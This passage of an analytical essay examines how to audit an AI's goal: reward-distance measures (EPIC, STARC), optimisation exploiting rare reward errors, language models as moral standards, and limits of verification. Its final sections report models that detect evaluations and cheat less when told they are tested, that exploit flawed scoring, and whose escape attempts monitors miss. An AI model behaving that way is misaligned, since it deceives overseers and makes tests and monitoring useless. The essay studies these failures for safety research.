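where S, A and S′ are random states and actions and E is the average over them. If shaping has raised the reward for arriving at s′, it has lowered the average reward for leaving s′ to match, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions (steps from one state to another) and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). For the three outcomes in the table, where there is no shaping to remove, this is the corrected distance.

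Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A, its regret by R_A is at most

16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the rewards, and K depends on the sample. If either best policy makes some transition up to 1,000 times as often as the sample includes it, K has to be 1,000. The regret goes to zero as D goes to zero.

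For realistic distances, the limit can be too loose to help. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, ‖R_A‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, then regret can't exceed 200 whatever the distance. Even with K = 1, the formula improves on that only for distances below 0.125. With K = 1,000, the distance has to be below 0.000125.

In experiments, EPIC was more useful than this suggests. The researchers trained agents to steer around a wall to a target, using reward functions that other programs had learned. Agents trained with a reward function at an EPIC distance of 0.036 from the true one scored −5.5 on average, compared with −5.2 with the true one. With another, at a distance of 0.57, they scored −27.3. The distances, measured only in the original maze, also predicted which reward functions would do well after the researchers moved the wall.

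They then built a reward function designed to get a misleadingly small distance. It matched the true one except near a single spot on the far side of the wall, where the reward was higher than at the target. On transitions from random wandering, its distance from the true reward function was only 0.017, smaller than that of the reward function that had worked well, but an agent trained on it scored −30.4. A sample that combined random wandering with expert routes included that spot more often and gave a distance of about 0.40. The measured distance therefore depends heavily on whether the auditor's sample includes the places where the goals differ.

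### STARC and its criticism of EPIC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that regret should be measured against the difference between the best and worst achievable totals, whereas EPIC measures it against ‖R_A‖₂. If rewards run into the thousands but an agent's actions can change its total by at most one point, losing that point is the worst possible result, yet the loss is tiny relative to ‖R_A‖₂. They prove that EPIC gives no limit on regret measured their way. They also show that two reward functions can rank all policies identically in every environment and still have an EPIC distance above zero, so a large distance doesn't always mean that the two functions favor different behavior.

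STARC is their family of replacements. It removes shaping and scale, as EPIC does, and also a third irrelevant difference. If an action leads to one of two states at random, a reward function can pay more for one and less for the other without changing the action's average, and no ranking of policies will change. One STARC method removes both shaping and this difference by replacing R(s,a,s′) with the average of

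R(s,a,S′) − H(s) + γH(S′)

over the states S′ that action a could lead to. H(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would collect from s. The method then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance.

Let J₁(π) be the total that policy π earns under R₁, and let the range be the gap between the highest and lowest such totals. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

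J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ u × range × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the STARC distance and u is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low regret in the worst case. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

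Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the version of STARC closest to it in design. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes the improvement as marginal.

STARC is more precise because it uses information about how the environment works, whereas EPIC's limit can cover environments that nobody has seen. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower limit on regret for every environment, because regret is always zero in a world where actions have no effect. STARC is the better tool for a fixed task. But a superhuman AI could change what is possible in its environment, for instance by inventing new technology, and an auditor would then have measured the distance for a world that no longer existed.

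Estimating the distance can also be difficult. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward function with a shaped copy of it. The distance should have been 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the estimate was 0.90 because random sampling errors add up instead of cancelling. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward function was 1.71. The method still ranked five reward functions in the right order, which is enough to choose the best of several candidates but not enough for an auditor to know whether the best one is safe.

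Both measures obey the triangle inequality, so an auditor can chain comparisons together. If U is 0.03 from V, and V is 0.05 from what people really value, then U is at most 0.08 from what people really value. This avoids comparing U with people's values directly, but someone still has to justify the 0.05. Gleave and colleagues also suggest examining one learned reward function with interpretability tools and extending the conclusions to others close to it. If an unreadable goal turned out to be close to a readable one, people could learn about it by reading the readable one.

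### What an auditor needs access to

To compare goals, an auditor must be able to run U on any outcome or transition they choose. If U is a short pointer to part of the AI's world model, they also need that part. U and V must accept descriptions of the same outcomes, so if the AI represents the world in its own terms, the auditor needs a translation. STARC also requires samples of how the environment responds to actions.

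Developers already have this access to reward models, the separate networks that score a language model's answers during training. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends evaluating them with distance measures when the true rewards are available. But a system trained on a reward model may learn to pursue something else. In CoinRun, the training reward was exactly what the designers intended, so its distance from the intended reward was zero, but the agent still ran past the coin.

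Comparing behaviour requires much less access, because the auditor only has to put the AI in a situation and see what it does. But the auditor also learns less about the goal. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there, as the user would want. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. An auditor who could apply the agent's goal to all three outcomes would find the mistake by comparing B and C.

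An auditor might try to get round this by inferring the goal from behaviour and then comparing it with V. That inference relies on a model of how the agent turns goals into actions, including how much it discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a wide class of such models, any error in the assumed discount, however small, leaves some goals for which the inferred goal is at least about 0.5 away from the real one on the scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and prior knowledge about the goal might rule out such goals. Anyone who builds V by watching what people do faces the same difficulty.

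The strongest comparisons therefore require the extracted goal, which nobody can obtain today. That limits their practical use, but it isn't a defense of premise 4, because the argument starts from the assumption that researchers have the goal in a file.

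## What a comparison leaves unchecked

A random sample can show that an AI's goal U and a human-value model V rarely differ. But an AI that optimises U picks the plan that scores highest under U, not a random one, and a plan can score highly because of an error in U.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose an AI picks whichever of a million plans U scores highest. U gives 999,000 of the plans the same score as V does, but the other 1,000 are disastrous and U ranks them above all the rest. U and V agree on 99.9% of the plans, yet the AI picks a disastrous one every time. If U misrated only one plan this way, agreement would rise to 99.9999% and the AI would still pick that plan. An auditor who checked 3,000 plans at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad plan if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 0.3% chance if there were just one.

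A weaker AI might consider only some of the plans. The table assumes that it draws them at random and then picks the one U scores highest.

| Plans the AI considers | Chance that it picks a disastrous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The same goal is fairly safe in an AI that compares ten plans but almost certain to cause a disaster in one that compares ten thousand, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. Real systems don't draw plans at random, and if training has taught a system to produce plans that score highly on U, it may produce misrated ones much sooner.

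In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) describe an error-regret mismatch, in which a learned reward function has low average error but the policy that scores best on it has high regret under the true reward function. They prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data sets on which a reward function can have an error that low and still lead to high regret.

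The million plans show how both can be true. Treat V as the true standard for now, let scores run from 0 to 1, and let D(i) be the probability that plan i turns up in the auditor's data. If U's average error on that data is at most ε, the AI's regret is at most

ε / (the smallest D(i)).

This holds because the AI can prefer a worse plan to the best one only if U overrates the worse plan, underrates the best one, or both. The two errors must add up to at least the regret, and the average weights each error by how often its plan turns up. With a million equally likely plans, the regret can therefore be at most a million times ε. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, we need an average error below one in ten million. The 1,000 misrated plans, each off by about 1, produce an average error of about 0.001, which is ten thousand times too large.

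Fluri and colleagues find the same dependence on the rarest case when tasks have many steps. Any useful task has so many states and actions that some must be extremely rare in the data, so the error usually can't be made small enough to guarantee safety.

The second result relies on finding a bad policy that mostly visits situations the data hardly covers. A reward function could be right everywhere else and far too high in those situations, with almost no effect on its average error. Lukas Fluri's summary, also called *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, gives the example of a chatbot whose developers reward it for refusing dangerous requests. Harmful answers come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. That style is probably almost absent from the training data, so a reward model could score it highly and still look accurate, and the chatbot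 might then learn to give harmful answers in that style.

Adding cat emojis to the data would fix only that style. Suppose the permitted error is 0.001 and there are more than 1,000 harmful styles that don't overlap. The probabilities in the data add up to 1, so at least one style must have a probability below 0.001. No dataset is then safe. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist.

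In these worst-case results, a set of data counts as unsafe if even one dangerous reward function fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that function. Neural networks often do better than the worst case, and Fluri, in a summary, calls the results only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. But an auditor has more reason than a developer to worry about the worst case, because the audit is meant to find out whether this particular goal is one of the dangerous ones.

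### Comparing on the plans the AI would choose

The auditor can check the plans that the AI would actually pick. In the example, one comparison is enough to reveal the problem, because V gives a low score to the plan that U ranks highest. More generally, if half the auditor's sample consists of the AI's chosen plan, an average error of 0.001 means that U's score for that plan is off by at most 0.002. This doesn't prove that the plan is the best available, since U may score a better one too low. But the auditor mainly wants to rule out a disaster, and knowing that the chosen plan is good is enough for that.

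To find that plan, the auditor has to run the AI's search at full strength, with all the options the AI will have after its release, because a weaker search may find a different plan. According to the table, an auditor who had the AI consider 100 plans would usually see a harmless choice, but the same AI would almost certainly choose a disastrous plan once it could consider 10,000.

Applying V also requires predicting the plan's consequences. If the plan involves a technology that nobody has built, the best predictions may come from the AI itself. The auditor would then depend on the AI's world model being accurate and on its contents being translated into terms that V can evaluate.

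The AI will choose new plans as its circumstances change, so a single approval isn't enough, and the comparison must be repeated for every important decision. A computer could run these checks much faster than people could answer questions, but it would have to run a great many. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when a system acts often enough. At one failure in a million, a billion decisions would include about a thousand failures.

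Repeated checks also make an error more likely. Suppose V wrongly approves one disastrous plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent of U's. If the AI submits a single disastrous plan, V has a 99.9% chance of rejecting it. If the AI responds to each rejection by submitting the next plan from a list of 1,000 disastrous ones, the chance that V approves one is 63%. The AI is then in effect searching for a plan that both functions misjudge. After a rejection, people should therefore stop the AI and examine its goal rather than ask for another plan. If U and V learned from the same human writing, they may also share some mistakes, so V might approve even the first disastrous plan.

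### Whether a language model can be the standard

Comparing U with V is useful only if V is a good model of human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already close to providing one. He said people could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good or bad, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He expected that such a model would soon serve as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as a human at judging outcomes.

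Barnett called GPT-4's judgements legible in the sense that it gave them when people asked, which doesn't require anyone to read the network. He was claiming more than that GPT-4 understood human values, since an AI that understands them might lie about them or say nothing, but he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about them. An auditor needs V to be legible only in this sense.

Barnett directed the argument at Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his reading, they had treated writing down a function that captures human values and getting an AI to pursue it as two separate difficulties. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagines a person who wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a machine that grants the wish by throwing her out of it. GPT-4 would classify this as an outcome the person didn't want. Barnett concluded that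 the first difficulty was smaller than the institute had suggested, and that the complexity of value mostly shows that an AI has to learn values instead of having programmers write them down.

Soares replied that he had never expected AI to have trouble understanding ethics, and that most of the problem had always been getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. He also didn't accept that GPT-4 had solved the smaller part, choosing the goal. It is easy to know that you should call an ambulance if a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thinks it is much harder to name something that remains good when a superhuman AI optimises for it, and that being able to answer moral dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to work that out.

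Barnett answered that GPT-4 could nearly match whatever ability ordinary people have to name such things. Soares said that ordinary people can't name them, at least not directly, but that careful people might manage it by pointing an AI at the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. He said that pointing it at the conclusions GPT-4's model of a person would reach could turn out much worse, because small flaws in the model's imitation of reflection would add up. He also proposed a test that he expected the next models to fail. Researchers would train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it came up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition.

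Another participant thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked, while the institute's researchers meant what people would endorse after learning more, arguing with one another and coming up with new moral ideas. The participant thought GPT-4 could supply the first, but that the second was as hard as making original scientific discoveries. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so GPT-4's limits are no longer a good guide to what they can do. But even a model that could produce new moral ideas might not produce the ones people would.

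Which meaning matters depends on what the AI is for. Barnett pointed out that Arbital recommends building a task-directed AI before a Sovereign, and that a task-directed AI needs to know only enough about values to recognise a safe way to do its task. A model of what people say now would catch a plan that throws somebody's mother out of a window, but it would be much less useful for approving a plan for the next million years. A version of V that perfectly predicted the verdicts of ancient Greeks would have required glorious deaths in battle.

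### How well models predict moral judgements

We have a good deal of evidence about how well models predict what people say now. In a 2023 comparison, an older model, GPT-3.5, rated 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes this result but still rejects the idea that models can stand in for people in psychological research.

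A correlation that high leaves room for serious mistakes. Suppose a model matched the average human rating exactly on 452 of the scenarios but gave the opposite rating on the other 12, calling good what people called bad and vice versa. If those 12 were no more extreme than the rest, the correlation would still be about 0.95, but an optimiser would be searching for scenarios like them.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which people judged models' moral advice to be as good as that of professional ethicists, or better. These judgments are limited evidence that the advice is good, because a model that had learned to say what its readers approve of would also score well.

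Models are less reliable about how strongly people feel. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models come close to people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine study, which asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. But where people were divided, the models tended to give nearly the same answer every time. If 60% of people prefer one outcome and V picks it every time, V is right about the majority but may be badly wrong about how much would be lost by choosing the other outcome, which an auditor needs to know to estimate regret.

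The survey also reports that models' moral judgements change with the language and framing of the question. An auditor could use the same language and format every time. But when every decision is checked, the AI may describe its own plans, and it could learn which descriptions V rates higher.

V will also reflect some people more than others. Delphi, one model in the survey, learned from 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly by educated Americans. *Tracing Moral Foundations* warns that training on mostly English text can push models towards the values of rich Western societies, and that this bias may persist in models trained on several languages.

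*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison in which models identified the moral values expressed in a text better than people did. That comparison treated the answer most human labellers gave as the truth, which left mainly the less ambiguous texts. *Beyond Human Judgment* instead uses a statistical model of how the labellers disagree. It also notes that an earlier generation of language models predicted moral judgements well with enough training data, but did poorly on kinds of text they had not been trained on. An audit of a superhuman AI would consist largely of ambiguous and unfamiliar cases.

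Even when verdicts match, the reasons behind them may differ. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares models with existing data on people and finds that models can judge actions much as people do while attributing different motives to the people who performed them. Two judges might both approve of a large donation, one because it seems generous and the other because it seems a clever way to win praise. If the donor then gave anonymously, they might well disagree. Similarly, the CoinRun agent behaved correctly in training for a reason that stopped working when the coin moved.

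So current models are probably good enough to catch many obvious errors in a goal. But none of these results shows that the models are right about the strange outcomes a powerful optimiser would find. Studies that compare models with human verdicts couldn't easily show this either, because people haven't judged those outcomes.

### What people do and what they want

Without further assumptions, an auditor who doesn't want to rely on what people say can't work out their values from what they do instead. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that this is true even if the auditor knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

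One model describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π, but many different pairs fit. For example, someone who watches a keen but average chess player could explain her moves in at least four ways.

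| What the player wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| To lose | Fairly badly for that purpose, so that she often wins |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that would be the same whatever she wanted |

Watching more games doesn't help, because all four explanations predict the same moves. Giving her different games to play doesn't help either, because the observer already knows what she would do in each.

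Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show why that fails here, using Kolmogorov complexity. Any explanation can be turned into a program that outputs the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

The last two explanations in the table can be built directly from the behaviour, so their complexity is at most K(π) plus another small constant, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, which adds little more than two minus signs. The explanation that people find reasonable may well be the longest of the four, because it has to describe the player's weaknesses as well as her aims.

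In an ordinary programming language, then, a preference for simplicity gives no good reason to choose a person's actual values over their exact opposite.

People nonetheless understand one another quite well. When a beginner leaves her queen where her opponent can take it, everyone assumes that she wanted to keep it. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. If the beginner says "I didn't see that", her words are also behaviour, and they are evidence of what she wanted only if the observer assumes that she means them.

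This difficulty doesn't directly affect a language model that predicts moral verdicts, because researchers can compare its predictions with the verdicts people give. It does arise when an auditor treats those verdicts as people's values, because some verdicts are mistakes. Even with unlimited verdicts, the auditor can't identify the mistakes without assuming something about what counts as a mistake.

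### Who checks the standard

If V is the standard for U, V needs a standard too. That standard could be another model, but then someone would have to check that model.

For familiar outcomes, the chain can end with people, who could check V on a sample of 3,000 pairs. A computer could then compare V with U millions of times. People only have to do the laborious checking of V once, and can then use V to check many goals.

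For outcomes that people can't judge well, they would have to approve the method that produced V. Gabriel and Keeling suggest aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, so that people don't have to settle their disagreements about values first. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is still progress if the new problem is easier, but at some point people have to accept a method that no further method justifies.

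Großmann also argues that the standard may change, partly because of AI itself. In his example, people gradually become more willing to let AI act independently because they use it every day. Suppose an auditor built one V from judgements people made before an AI became popular and another from judgements made ten years later. A plan that fails under the earlier V might pass under the later one. Comparing the two models wouldn't show whether people had learned something or the AI had influenced the judgements used to audit it.

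This regress is a serious limit on auditing, but it has little to do with a goal's length. Someone who reads a one-page goal and finds it good is comparing it with their own sense of what is good, which nobody has audited either. That sense could be wrong in the same way the ancient Greeks' was. The human-value model adds one more step where errors can enter, because V is a copy of people's judgement and may be a poor one.

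### Agreement on very many objectives

Another objection is that human values might involve too many separate matters for people and an AI ever to get through. Nayebi (2025), later published as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, analysed this possibility. In the paper's model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until they agree to within ε on each of M objectives, with probability at least 1 − δ.

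Nayebi proves a lower bound on how much the agents have to communicate. The bound rises with the number of objectives and the number of agents, and no amount of computing power or rationality lets them avoid it. In an extreme case, people might have a separate objective for every possible state of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Even one bit for each objective would be far more than anyone could exchange.

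The bound comes from a worst case. Real values surely have more pattern, since you can usually infer something about what people think of one state from what they think of similar ones. The bound is still a good argument for giving an AI a few objectives instead of everything people value, as Nayebi does with the five scores in his design for a corrigible assistant.

However, the bound concerns reaching agreement, and an auditor only needs to check whether U and V already agree. Checking can take much less communication, just as 30 bits were enough to check whether two enormous files matched. Nayebi's result therefore doesn't show that auditing a goal with many objectives is impossible.

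An auditor can show that U and V agree on nearly all of the 10³⁰ objectives by sampling about 3,000 of them. To make sure that they agree on every one, the auditor could use the 30-bit method, which needs very little communication. But each side would first have to work out its answer on all 10³⁰ objectives, which is an impossible amount of computation.

A mathematical proof might cover every case without going through them one by one, but some discouraging results do apply to checking. Großmann lists several, including Ayushi Agarwal's (2026) result that deciding whether a simple kind of neural network has some alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that the time taken by any known method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For systems that can run any program, no method works in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence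 (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure for certifying the safety of a highly expressive AI can be infallible, complete and tractable at once.

An auditor can give up one of those three. An auditor who samples gives up infallibility in return for speed. A strict auditor could instead give up completeness by rejecting every system they can't prove safe, including some that are safe. Developers would then have a reason to build systems that are easy to verify. Großmann notes that the hardness results don't rule out success with restricted systems and properties.

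Length isn't the main obstacle in these results either. The 100-state machine that might simulate all of evolution is very short, but nobody could prove much about what it would do. A long goal with a simple structure might be much easier to verify than that machine.

### When an AI suspects a test

Until someone can extract an AI's goal, auditors have to rely mostly on its behaviour, which may be different during an audit. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models before their release, reports that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

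Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring whether the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. An investigator with tools for looking inside the model reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met that standard, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The 43% therefore doesn't show whether the model behaved better than it otherwise would have, or by how much.

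In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did measure a change, in a small experiment on a related model, Fable 5.2. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark for measuring behaviour, so an auditor who saw only those runs would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

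These findings come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative, but the other results are consistent with them. On a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws, and peralice's impression was that it was no more honest than Opus 5.5 in such settings. A model can look much safer on tests because it has become better at recognising them.

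Suppose an AI with a bad goal behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects 96% of tests. Each test then has only a 4% chance of revealing anything. If its suspicions were independent from one test to the next, 100 tests would still have a 98% chance of catching it. But they probably aren't independent. The AI may fail to suspect only the tests where it has nothing to gain by misbehaving, and then the auditor would learn no more from a thousand tests than from ten.

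One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies deploy AI. Another is to monitor the AI after its release, when its actions have real consequences. Such monitoring is also becoming harder. In AISI's least protected simulated environment, a monitor that could see only the AI's actions missed 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts, not counting the many runs in which it refused to try. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

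Calculating U's scores from the file would avoid much of this problem. But V may well be a language model too, and may be able to distinguish an audit from ordinary use. People who check V on 3,000 familiar pairs would want to know that it answers the same way when a question comes from a machine and concerns the future of the world.
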